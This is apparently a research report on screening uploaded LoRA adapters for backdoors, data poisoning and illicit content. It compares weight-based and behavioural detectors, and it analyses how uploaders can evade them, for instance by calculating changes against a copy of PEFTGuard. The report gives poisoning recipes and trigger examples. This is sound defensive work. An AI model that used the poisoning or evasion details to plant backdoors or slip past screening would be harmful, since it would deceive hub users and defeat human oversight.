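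The main collections of backdoored language-model adapters avoid the most obvious training differences between clean and backdoored adapters. Sun and colleagues drew the data for both kinds from the same task datasets, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues gave all their adapters the same rank and changed the same layer in each. Rank therefore cannot explain those perfect scores, but the particular poisoning method still could.

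### Testing on attacks the detector has not seen

Z-PEFT calculates its 16 spectral statistics separately for each attention head. It multiplies the head's rows of B by A and finds the singular values of the product. It does this for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two. Splitting by head makes local changes easier to see. If 32 heads have equal Frobenius norms and poisoning doubles one of them, the norm of the whole matrix rises by less than 5 percent. Pitzalis and colleagues also expected spectral statistics to carry over to new attacks better than raw weights, because a classifier can more easily learn the details of a particular trigger from raw weights.

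The main test used Llama 2 7B adapters for sorting news stories into four categories. Every backdoor makes the model answer "World", but the attacks use four types of trigger: a rare string of letters (RIPPLES), a fixed sentence (InsertSent), a grammatical pattern (Syntactic) and biblical style (StyleBkd).

When trained on one attack and tested on another, Z-PEFT had an average AUROC of 0.872 over the twelve combinations, and PEFTGuard had 0.815. Z-PEFT did better in eight of the twelve. Scores varied widely between combinations. A detector trained on StyleBkd scored 0.996 on Syntactic, perhaps because both attacks rewrite the whole input, but one trained on Syntactic scored only 0.601 on RIPPLES, which inserts a single odd string.

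A hub would train on every attack it knew about, so the researchers also trained on three attacks at a time and tested on the fourth:

| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-number detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

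The five-number detector is the first version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method.

Z-PEFT's mean of 0.943 is good evidence that different backdoors leave something in common in the weights, because a detector that had learned only the trigger would have failed on a new one. However, the held-out attack differed from the training attacks only in its trigger. It used the same dataset, payload, base model and 5 percent poisoning rate.

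In the next experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a more varied mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and adapter types, leaving out one configuration at a time. It still scored between 0.878 and 0.998 on the four news attacks, but only 0.635 on an attack called Alpaca, in which the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" makes an instruction-following model produce toxic text. The training data did include a similar attack, called Hard, which also produces toxic text but uses a sentence containing "Manchester United" as its trigger.

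When Z-PEFT's training data included some Alpaca adapters, it scored 1.000 on the others. So the poisoning was detectable from the weights, but only after the detector had trained on labelled examples of that attack. A hub would have no such examples of a new attack.

Training on a mixture can also lower Z-PEFT's score. In a separate test using only the Hard attack, Z-PEFT trained on every rank except 256 and then scored 0.9999 on rank 256. When it trained on the whole mixture, again without the rank-256 Hard adapters, it scored 0.887 on them. A single classifier apparently fits each kind of adapter less well when it has to cover many kinds, but a hub that doesn't know which attack to expect would need such a classifier.

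### New ranks and new types of adapter

Z-PEFT worked well on unseen ranks as long as the attack stayed the same. Pitzalis and colleagues left out one rank at a time, from 8 to 2048. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every left-out rank up to 1024 and 0.96 for 2048, so the detector cannot have relied on recognising particular ranks.

They then left out one type of adapter at a time. LoRA has several variants that train the two thin matrices somewhat differently:

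| Adapter type left out of training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DoRA | 1.000 |
| LoRA+ | 1.000 |
| LoRA | 0.996 |
| QLoRA | 0.992 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

AdaLoRA is the exception because it directly changes the spectrum that Z-PEFT measures. It writes the update as PΛQ, where Λ holds adjustable strengths, and uses those strengths to decide how much rank each matrix should have.

An AUROC of 0.263 is worse than guessing, meaning that the clean AdaLoRA adapter looked more suspicious than the backdoored one in about three quarters of the pairs. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.737, but a hub would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that it should reverse them. When the training data included some of these adapters, Z-PEFT scored 1.000 on the remaining AdaLoRA adapters. As with Alpaca, the weights contained the information needed to detect the backdoor, but the correct way to interpret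 it depended on how the adapter was trained.

The accuracy figures reported with these scores are less useful to a hub because the researchers set each threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a hub would not know. They acknowledge this and recommend treating accuracy as another measure of how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from the rest.

### Whether the comparison was fair

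The five-number detector didn't work on this collection, even for attacks it was trained on. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on RIPPLES and tested it on other RIPPLES adapters, it scored 0.452. The equivalent scores were 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd. Its score on a given attack also hardly changed when they trained it on a different one. Its mean of 0.468 in the table of left-out attacks, much worse than its rivals' results, is therefore little evidence about transfer between attacks.

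Most of the possible reasons for the failure concern the adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed the detector for rank-16 adapters that change only layer 21 of Llama 3.2 3B, so the whole backdoor had to be in the layer the detector reads. The news adapters have rank 256 and spread their changes over all 32 layers of a different model. The researchers argued in the first version of their paper that a backdoor blends into ordinary training noise at ranks above 16.

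The detector also adds together the updates to four attention matrices, but Pitzalis and colleagues had only the query and value updates because PADBench supplies no others. A fairer test might have been possible, since Sun and colleagues trained some adapters that change all four matrices. PEFTGuard classified those adapters without a mistake.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected any summary shorter than their current 20 numbers to be less reliable. The five-number version's poor result supports this, but it is not evidence that the 20-number version would also fail.

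PEFTGuard had a different disadvantage. Its inputs did not fit in memory, so the program had to keep reloading them from disk, and Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training after 24 hours. By then, PEFTGuard had gone through the training adapters almost three times. They do not mention using a graphics processor, which would normally make this kind of network much faster to train.

PEFTGuard's results suggest that the time limit lowered its scores. After training on StyleBkd alone, it scored 0.965 on InsertSent and 0.986 on Syntactic. After training on three attacks, including StyleBkd, it scored 0.802 and 0.850. More relevant examples should not normally make a classifier that much worse. The time limit may not be the whole explanation, because Z-PEFT's score on Syntactic also fell, from 0.996 to 0.910. The scores after each detector trained on a single attack, 0.872 against 0.815, are probably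 a better comparison of the two than 0.943 against 0.840.

The difference in cost is not in doubt:

| | Training | Scoring the test adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Five-number detector | 1.45 minutes | 0.67 minutes |
| Z-PEFT | 30.7 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| PEFTGuard | Stopped at 24 hours | 1.22 hours |

Z-PEFT spends nearly all of its time calculating the statistics, and then classifies the whole test set in about a second. A hub could therefore store the statistics and retrain the classifier in minutes whenever somebody discovered a new attack. Fast retraining may matter more than a few points of AUROC for a detector that needs examples of each attack.

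### A statistic that worked on one model

Lelle's simpler detector uses only the standard deviation of the update's size across an adapter's matrices. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this standard deviation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones.

The same experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B used four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The clean values ranged from 5.78 to 6.32 and the poisoned ones from 5.73 to 6.42, in units of 10⁻⁵. Eleven of the poisoned adapters had values below the highest clean value, and the AUROC was 0.65. Lelle tried 19 statistics of this kind, and none had an AUROC above 0.70. The best flagged nine of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones.

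The random seed had a larger effect than the poisoning. In these experiments, the seed sets the adapter's initial weights, the order of the training data and which examples are poisoned. With one seed, every 7B adapter had a value between 5.73 and 6.00, no matter how much of its training data was poisoned. With another, the values were all between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning had shifted the average by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of the standard deviation on the larger one.

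Even the AUROC of 0.65 may be too high, because some of the remaining separation between poisoned and clean adapters could come from the seed. Nine of the 19 poisoned adapters, including all the most heavily poisoned, used the seed with the 6.23 to 6.42 range, compared with one of the four clean ones.

More clean adapters would not solve this. As Lelle points out, they would probably raise the highest clean value and force the threshold up. Comparing each upload with a clean adapter trained from the same seed might help, but a hub doesn't know the seed.

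On a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of the sizes scored 0.56, but four other statistics, including the average size, separated the groups perfectly. Lelle takes this as a sign that weight-level detection can work on each model once someone finds the right statistic. But the test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in twenty, so chance alone would produce about one perfect score among 19 statistics. Four is more than that, but three of the four average the same sizes over different sets of matrices, so they are not independent successes.

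Adapter rank caused a more predictable failure. The table gives the range of the original statistic on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in units of 10⁻⁵, and the effect of using the rank-16 threshold of 10.52.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | None |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | All the poisoned ones |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | All, clean and poisoned |

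At every rank, poisoned adapters score only a few percent higher than clean ones, whereas doubling the rank raises every score by more than a fifth. A hub can correct for rank by keeping a separate threshold for each rank, but it is harder to correct for settings that the file doesn't reveal. All of Lelle's adapters used the same learning rate and 200 training steps, so the experiment doesn't show how many clean adapters would cross the threshold if their makers had trained them for longer.

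### Flags on backdoors that do not work

Some of Lelle's results help show whether the statistic measures harm. Lelle poisoned adapters by adding copies of prompt injections to the training data, each with the trigger in front and mislabelled "benign". About 23 such examples, added to 546 ordinary ones, were enough to create a reliable backdoor in the 1.5B model. With ten or fewer, the trigger worked no more often than on a clean adapter.

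The size statistic was still above the threshold for the adapters trained with three, five and ten poisoned examples (10.60, 11.01 and 11.13). The last two values are higher than the 10.79 average for adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked about a third of the time. So the statistic reflected something about the training data, whether or not the adapter had learned to misbehave.

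PEFTGuard's perfect score on AdaLoRA backdoors that rarely work also suggests that detectors recognise how an adapter was trained rather than whether it is harmful. A hub might want to catch failed poisoning attempts, but contradictory labels also occur by accident, and a model may need larger weight changes to fit them with or without a trigger. Lelle's clean adapters were all trained on the unaltered dataset. An adapter trained with the same number of mislabelled examples but no trigger would have been a useful comparison, because if the statistic flagged it too, it would be detecting bad labels.

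### A behavioural test that transferred better

Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapter. It puts each of 21 short phrases in front of known prompt injections and records how often the adapter wrongly calls the result benign. The detector uses two numbers, the average error rate across phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. For one heavily poisoned adapter, the highest rate was 100 percent and the average was 32 percent, a gap of 68 percentage points, compared with 2 points for a clean adapter.

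Lelle set the threshold for the gap at 0.025, just above the gaps of the four clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The same threshold classified every adapter correctly on two other models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.016 and the six poisoned ones had gaps of at least 0.38. On Llama 3.2 1B, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.012 and the three poisoned ones had gaps of at least 0.16. The gap did much better than the size statistic because the normal size of a weight update varies between models, whereas an error rate means the same thing on any model.

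The evidence about false positives is very thin, however. The transfer tests included only two clean adapters, and clearing both is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 78 percent. The threshold also leaves very little margin, because the test uses 60 prompt injections and a single changed answer moves the error rate for a phrase by 1.7 percentage points. In a later experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with a longer list of phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031. Lelle doesn't mention that the detector would have flagged it. The hub could raise the threshold, since most poisoned adapters are far above it, but a threshold of 0.10 would miss about a fifth of the poisoned adapters in the original group.

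The detector also depends on having phrases close to the trigger in its list. The original trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites a numbered internet standard. The Qwen 1.5B adapters reacted to almost any phrase containing "RFC" and a number, so five other RFC citations in the list were enough to find the backdoor without the trigger. With all the RFC phrases removed, the gap identified 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters.

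Llama adapters trained on the same data learned to react to the token "per" at the start of the input, and even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" set off the backdoor 85 to 90 percent of the time. A list of phrases that works for one base model may therefore miss the backdoor in another.

Lelle then poisoned new Qwen 1.5B adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". These backdoors worked 79 percent of the time on average, but they responded only to close variants of the phrase. When the detector's list contained no such variants, the gaps for the three poisoned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for the clean one. The average error rate worked slightly better and flagged two of the three. The behavioural detector therefore transfers across models but not to triggers unlike the ones it tries, so using it still requires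 guessing the trigger.

The signs of a backdoor can also reverse in tests that run the adapter. Lelle tried STRIP, an older method that adds random harmless text to an input and measures how uncertain the answer becomes. STRIP treats unusually steady answers as a sign of a backdoor. On three clean and three poisoned adapters, the clean ones always gave steadier answers, so the AUROC was 0. Z-PEFT had the same kind of reversal on AdaLoRA.

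Finally, the behavioural test requires knowing what the adapter is for. A hub would have to prepare inputs with known correct answers for each task, which is practical for a prompt-injection filter but not for an adapter that writes stories.

### Controls that support a real signal

The best evidence that weights reveal more than the training recipe is still Africa and colleagues' experiment on the apparent age of faces. They randomised the training settings and took every face from one dataset. They could still identify the subject from the weights after replacing the real captions with random ones, so the detector did not rely on the captions' wording.

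These controls cover a limited range. The adapters had rank 8, 16 or 32, one of three learning rates, and one of two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, which are nearly the same algorithm. All of them trained for 100 passes through their data. The survey of 63,288 real image adapters in the same paper suggests how much wider the range is on a hub:

| Feature of the real adapters | Share |
|---|---|
| Rank 8, 16 or 32 | 65.5% |
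| Rank 4 or lower | 22.3% |
| Rank 64 or 128 | 6.9% |
| Changes only feed-forward or projection layers | 20.5% |
| Made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.0% |
| Made for a version of FLUX | 68.7% |

The mismatch in base models is minor, since the age result also held on a version of FLUX. The fifth of adapters that don't change the attention layers are a bigger problem, because the detector uses only attention matrices and would have nothing to measure.

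In the same paper, Africa and colleagues made 60 adapters that learned age only behind a trigger and 60 that learned it openly, and a classifier separated the two groups perfectly from their weights. But this result has a weakness that the age experiment avoids, because the hidden-trigger adapters were also trained on extra harmless images to keep their ordinary behaviour normal. The classifier may have detected those images, or the training procedure that uses them, which many people also use for innocent purposes.

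The strongest evidence of a real signal in language models is that Z-PEFT succeeded on attacks and ranks left out of its training, which shows that the detector had learned more than a single trigger or rank. No experiment on language models has combined that kind of test with randomised learning rates, training lengths and seeds. Lelle's results on the 7B model suggest that such variation could completely hide a weak signal.

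### What would settle the matter

The most informative experiment would train adapters in matched pairs, one harmful and one benign. Both would use the same base model, training method, rank, learning rate, number of steps, seed and source of data, and would differ only in the harmful examples. Researchers could then measure how often the detector scores the harmful adapter higher. Training settings could not explain a high rate, because they would be identical within each pair. Repeating the experiment with many different settings would show whether the result depends on a particular combination.

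Two more kinds of benign adapter would help to show whether a detector responds to harm or to features that usually accompany it. One would be trained on data with labelling errors but no trigger. The other would have a harmless trigger, such as a code word that makes a chatbot answer in French. That adapter works by the same mechanism as a backdoored one, so a detector that flags both is detecting hidden rules whether or not they are harmful. Image hubs especially need this second control because their users often choose a rare word to call up a character or style.

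A detector that scores perfectly on matched pairs might still fail on adapters that researchers didn't make. Pitzalis and colleagues caution that PADBench cannot represent the full variety of adapters in use, and that naturally occurring backdoors may look different. Testing a detector on real uploads requires a labelled sample, drawn at random from one hub so that the harmful and benign adapters don't come from separate sources. Testers could label many chatbots by running them, but an authorised organisation would have to label suspected CSAM adapters. Hidden backdoors would be the hardest to label, because a model that passes every test may still have one.

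A hub could begin with a smaller study that needs no harmful examples. It could run Z-PEFT or a similar detector on a few thousand ordinary adapters and check whether the highest-scoring ones share a rank, a training program or an adapter type. If most of the flagged adapters used AdaLoRA, for example, the hub would know that the detector was picking up the adapter type rather than harm.

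## Can an uploader who knows the detector avoid it?

Many of the detectors in the previous section failed on adapters whose makers had not tried to fool them. An adaptive uploader, who knows how a screen works and changes a file to pass it, should be harder to catch. Researchers have tested three kinds of change on adapters: ordinary processing, such as storing the weights at lower precision; simple deliberate changes, such as adding random noise; and changes calculated using a copy of the detector. Some detectors still work very well after ordinary processing and random noise. Of the adapter detectors described so far, only PEFTGuard has been tested against changes calculated using a copy, and it missed every backdoored adapter under the strongest of them.

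### What a change to the file cannot alter

Some changes to an adapter file leave the model exactly as it was. If R is any invertible r × r matrix, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A gives the same update:

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = B(RR⁻¹)A = BA

Doubling B and halving A, for instance, makes B four times as large relative to A without changing the model. Two of the statistics Lelle tried used this ratio and separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with AUROCs of 0.867 and 0.875. A hub should ignore them anyway, because the ratio depends on how somebody wrote the file and not on what the adapter does.

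Multiplying the whole update by a constant does change the model, but only some measurements change with it, as the table shows.

| Measurement | B and A rewritten, same product | Whole adapter rescaled | Each matrix rescaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of B relative to A | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Singular values and norms | Same | Change | Change |
| Size of one matrix's update relative to another's | Same | Same | Changes |
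| Concentration, entropy, effective rank, stable rank, kurtosis | Same | Same | Same |
| Directions of the singular vectors | Same | Same | Same |

LoRA also multiplies BA by a scaling constant, so a hub should include that constant when it calculates ΔW. Otherwise, two adapters that behave identically could get different scores.

Most published detectors use some measurements that rescaling changes. In Z-PEFT, 11 of the 16 statistics for each attention head depend on the size of the update. Eight of the numbers in the 20-number detector also do, but they seem to be the least useful. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each type of measurement alone, the leading singular value and the norm had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.75 to 0.98 for concentration, entropy and kurtosis. The detector might therefore lose little accuracy without the size measurements,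 although the researchers did not try removing them.

Lelle's best statistic on the smallest Qwen model is easier to evade because it depends entirely on size, and the highest value for a poisoned adapter was only about 6 percent above the threshold. But Lelle also measured the average size of the attention updates relative to the feed-forward updates, which rescaling the whole adapter does not change. This ratio averaged 0.758 in clean adapters and 0.746 in poisoned ones, and had an AUROC of 0.992, so a hub could have used it for that model with almost the same accuracy.

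### Precision, noise and rescaling

Africa and colleagues altered their face adapters in several ways and scored them with a detector trained on unaltered ones:

| Change to the adapter | AUROC for apparent age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Stored at 16-bit precision | 0.992 |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 0.992 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 0.990 |
| Multiplied by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
| Norms equalised | 0.992 |
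| Random noise, half the scale of the weights | 0.989 |
| Random noise, same scale as the weights | 0.985 |
| Random noise, twice the scale of the weights | 0.971 |

The rescaling results follow from the algebra, since the detector uses only the leading left singular vector, u₁, which rescaling does not change. The precision and noise results are real evidence because those changes move u₁ slightly.

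Noise twice as large as the weights does little damage because random noise spreads over every direction in a matrix, while a trained update is concentrated in a few. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random numbers, the largest singular value is only about 6 percent of the Frobenius norm, compared with 100 percent in a rank-1 update. If the noise has twice the update's norm, its strongest direction is therefore about 13 percent as strong as the update's only direction. By the bound that Africa and colleagues prove, this can turn u₁ by at most about 8 degrees.

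For updates of higher rank, the bound depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. If they are nearly equal, a small disturbance can swap their order and give the detector a completely different vector. A hub can check this gap for each matrix and treat the reading as unreliable when the gap is small. Using the top three singular vectors should also help, as long as the third singular value is clearly larger than the fourth.

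The precision test applies to adapters uploaded on their own. If someone merges an adapter into a full model and quantises the result, the rounding errors depend on the size of the base model's weights, which are usually much larger than the update. Africa and colleagues did not test that case, nor did they test stacked or repeatedly fine-tuned adapters.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only rescaling, which made their raw-weight classifier less accurate but did not harm Gaussian probing. The raw-weight classifier's false positive rate rose by 20 percent, so a classifier that relies on the size of the weights can wrongly flag more harmless adapters as well as miss harmful ones. Probing was not mathematically guaranteed to withstand rescaling, because an adapter's strength affects the activity that the probe records, so this result counts in its favour.

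However, they rescaled the ordinary adapters as well as the sexual ones, whereas a real uploader could change only their own. Rescaling is also one of the simplest changes an uploader could make, though they call it "a representative adversarial manipulation". They are more careful in their conclusion, where they call for research on other kinds of attack.

Neither group reports whether the altered adapters still produced the intended images. A good robustness test has to measure this as well as whether they pass the screen, because an adapter that passes but no longer works is no use to its uploader.

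### Subjects hidden behind a trigger

A trigger hides an adapter's subject from people who run the adapter with ordinary prompts. Africa and colleagues tried to identify the age group in the 60 hidden-trigger adapters and 60 open ones described earlier, to see whether the subject also disappears from the weights.

For the open adapters, u₁ identified the age group perfectly. For the hidden ones, the average AUROC was 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as the researchers' test with shuffled labels confirms. The paper instead describes 0.83 as far above a "0.33 chance floor", which is the accuracy of guessing among three groups. The result for children is still strong, but the one for youths is much closer to guessing than the paper implies.

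The scores also appear to come from classifiers that Africa and colleagues trained and tested within each group. If so, the detector was trained on labelled examples of this kind of hiding, and a hub that trained its detector only on open adapters might do worse. The samples are also small, with about 20 adapters for each age if the groups were equal.

An uploader might also dilute the unwanted material with ordinary images. In a separate experiment, the researchers mixed faces into unrelated training data. When faces made up 5 to 10 percent of the mixture, u₁ separated the mixed adapters from pure ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88, rising to 1.00 when faces made up half. However, detecting that an adapter has learned some faces is easier than determining whose faces they are or the people's ages.

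These experiments hide the subject from users and moderators, not from a weight detector. Africa and colleagues found two other ways of evading their detector that were "moderately effective", and withheld the details so as not to help offenders. This was sensible, but it means the published table leaves out the most effective changes they know of. The table is evidence that the detector withstands the changes listed, but it doesn't show the worst case.

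### Changes calculated with a copy of the detector

Sun and colleagues gave PEFTGuard a much harder test by assuming that the attacker had trained a second copy of the detector on the same adapters with the same settings. This is realistic because PEFTGuard's training collection is public. The attacker uses the copy to calculate small changes that make a finished adapter look benign, then submits the altered adapter to the original detector.

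The researchers altered backdoored Llama 2 7B adapters for classifying film reviews, using random noise and four methods of calculating the changes. The table shows the strongest noise and one calculated attack at three strengths.

| Change | Adapters that escaped | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Strongest random noise | 0% | 64.6% | 79.3% |
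| Calculated, small | 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Calculated, medium | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Calculated, large | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |

Adding random noise to an adapter never got it past PEFTGuard, even when the noise ruined the adapter. PEFTGuard takes just over a billion numbers as input, and a random change to that many numbers typically has only about 1/33,000 of its length along any given direction. An attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate a change that has far more of its length along the directions that lower the detector's score. The noise results are therefore almost no evidence that PEFTGuard would resist such an attacker.

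At medium strength, the attack in the table let nearly two thirds of the adapters escape PEFTGuard with no loss of ordinary accuracy, and their triggers still worked about four times in five on average. Sun and colleagues conclude that escaping PEFTGuard significantly degrades the model and sets the attacker back considerably. That describes this attack poorly, but it is true of one of their attacks, in which 92 percent of adapters escaped but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 44.9 percent and the trigger worked only 13.9 percent of the time.

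The average for the large change is also misleading. The trigger's success rate averaged 45.5 percent with a standard deviation of 48.1 percentage points, close to the maximum of 49.8 possible for that average. If that spread is across adapters, the trigger must have worked either almost always or almost never in nearly all of them. So a little under half the adapters probably kept a reliable backdoor. All of these escaped detection, and an uploader needs only one.

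An attacker without the same training data might do worse than the one in this experiment, while an attacker who took the detector into account when training the adapter, instead of altering it afterwards, might do better.

The spectral detectors have not been given even this test. Pitzalis and colleagues leave attackers who imitate benign spectra to future work, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call resistance to fully adaptive attackers an open problem. These detectors may be easier to avoid, because they reduce the weights to a few statistics. Four rank-16 updates contain hundreds of thousands of weights, and many different settings of those weights will produce the same 20 summary numbers, so the detector cannot distinguish between them even if they make the model behave differently.

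*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes weight analysis as "susceptible to evasion attacks". It suggests adversarial training, in which defenders repeatedly create altered models that the detector misses and add them, correctly labelled, to the detector's training data. It also suggests using weight analysis as a quick first check, followed by trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

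Trigger inversion would give a moderator a candidate trigger to verify, and it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. But Reese and colleagues also consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs. For a chatbot, the second check may therefore be no harder to avoid than the first.

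### Whether hiding costs too much

The main reason for optimism is that an adapter has to change the model to have any effect. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that spreading a backdoor's update more thinly would weaken the backdoor. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that an uploader can easily change the size of an update but cannot remove the signal of its content without changing what the adapter does. In the simple model behind u₁, an adapter for a subject must push the image generator's internal state in that subject's direction, so removing the direction also removes the subject.

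This argument is strongest for measurements close to the behaviour itself and weaker for summaries of the weights, because very different weights can produce similar behaviour. The ten edited Gemma models described earlier all had refusals removed for much the same purpose, yet the changes to their weights were nearly perpendicular.

Using few poisoned examples to avoid detection may also weaken a backdoor less in larger models. Lelle found that 15 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked 96 percent of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 25 percent of the time in a single run on the 1.5B model. The weight statistics were also much worse at detecting poisoned adapters on the 7B model.

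Even if hiding usually ruins an adapter, an uploader with a copy of the detector can make many versions, test them privately and upload one that both passes and works. If each version independently had a 5 percent chance of doing both, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The true figure could be lower because the attempts would resemble one another, but an uploader can also learn from each failure. The difficulty of evasion therefore depends on how much work it takes to produce one successful version, not on the average loss of effectiveness.

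Many uploaders won't try to evade a detector. People who repackage someone else's uncensored model, or who openly advertise what their model does, have little reason to study how detection works. A screen that a skilled attacker can evade may still stop most careless uploads, but passing it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### Secret detectors and repeated attempts

Keeping the detector secret makes private testing harder. The uploader then has to guess how it works or test files by submitting them to the hub, which can watch for such attempts. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask researchers who find a weakness in the system to report it privately, and encourage publication once every organisation using the system has a fix.

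If a hub kept its detector completely secret, outside researchers couldn't check the false positive rate, and people whose adapters the hub wrongly removed would find it hard to object. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and its test results but withhold the trained classifier, its threshold and some of its training data.

How much this protects the hub depends on whether an outsider could build a good copy of the detector. A detector trained on real CSAM adapters is hard to reproduce because only authorised organisations can hold the examples. The age detector is lawful to build because Africa and colleagues deliberately used harmless images from open datasets, but this also makes it easier for an uploader to copy and practise against. None of these studies measured how well an attack works when the copy is only approximate.

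Even if the detector is secret, each decision to accept or reject a file reveals something about it. Hubs can reduce this by limiting how many adapters a new account may submit, reviewing them in batches and never showing the score. These limits are weak if people can easily open more accounts, but the hub can also compare weight updates across accounts, as with the library of known updates. If someone adds a perpendicular change one-tenth as long as the original update, the old and new updates still have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Separate training runs usually have far lower similarities, so a series of near-copies would stand out. An uploader could avoid the match by retraining each time, but every attempt would then take more compute.

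Using several detectors also makes evasion harder. In Lelle's experiment on the 1.5B model, the behavioural test missed six poisoned adapters when its list contained no phrases resembling the trigger, but the weight statistic caught all six. Africa and colleagues' weight-based detector and Gaussian probing also made different mistakes on image adapters. However, these adapters were not designed to avoid either check, and no published experiment shows whether one altered file could pass both. If an adapter changes only parts of the model that the detector doesn't read, a hub should mark it as unscreened, not as safe. Adapters that are harmless on their own can also be harmful when a user combines them.

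A hub can screen old uploads again whenever it improves its detector. This makes private testing less useful, because uploaders can't test against future detectors. Rescreening would also take little storage or computing time. Z-PEFT's statistics for 850 adapters take up 164 mebibytes, so those for a million similar adapters would need about 200 gigabytes. Once Pitzalis and colleagues had the statistics, they needed 3.9 minutes to select features and fit the classifier. If the new detector flags one adapter, the hub can also look more closely at everything else from the same account. The hub cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so rescreening works best for adapters that are still spreading.

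## How many flags would be correct when harmful uploads are rare?

A detector can be wrong about most of the files it flags, even when nobody tries to evade it. Harmless uploads on a hub far outnumber harmful ones, so a low false positive rate can still produce many more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose a hub screens 100,000 adapters, 100 of them harmful, with a detector that flags 95 percent of harmful adapters and 1 percent of harmless ones. The detector flags 95 harmful adapters and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, so the precision is 8.7 percent.

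The general formula uses the prevalence π (the share of uploads that are harmful), the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F:

precision = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

| Harmful adapters per 100,000 | T | F | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
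| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

When harmful uploads are rare, about half the flags are correct if the false positive rate equals the fraction of uploads that are harmful times the fraction of harmful uploads the screen catches. With one harmful adapter in a thousand, that takes a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. At that rate, catching every harmful adapter instead of 95 percent of them would barely raise the share of flags that are correct.

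When few uploads are harmful, a detector can have high accuracy and still be wrong about most of the uploads it flags. Pitzalis and colleagues report that Z-PEFT was 97.9 percent accurate on the kinds of adapter it was trained on. They set the threshold to flag exactly as many adapters as were backdoored, so the number of false flags equals the number of misses. If half the test adapters were backdoored, Z-PEFT flagged 2.1 percent of the clean ones. With the same error rates on a hub where one adapter in a thousand is backdoored, only 4.5 percent of its flags would be correct.

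### The same calculation on a real repository

No hub has published figures like these for a weight detector, but researchers have run similar tests on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can share code. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a malware detector on about 92,000 PyPI packages collected over 37 days. Only 216 of them, about one in 425, were malicious.

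| Maximum false positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Malicious packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% | 90.7% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% | 83.3% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% | 42.6% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% | 35.6% |

The invented example was too favorable to the detector because it kept detection at 95 percent while the false positive rate fell. Reducing false positives normally means raising the threshold, which makes the detector miss more harmful uploads. On PyPI, lowering the false positive rate from 1 to 0.1 percent raised precision to just over half but lost about half the correct flags.

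At a false positive rate of 1 percent, earlier versions of the detector caught roughly 95 percent of malicious packages in the test data but only 69 percent of those on PyPI. Adding real PyPI packages to the training data recovered some of the loss. Montaruli and colleagues cite another detector whose precision dropped from about 95 percent to 18.5 percent when its makers tried it on real packages. Weight detectors could easily have a similar drop, since researchers made nearly all the adapters used to test them.

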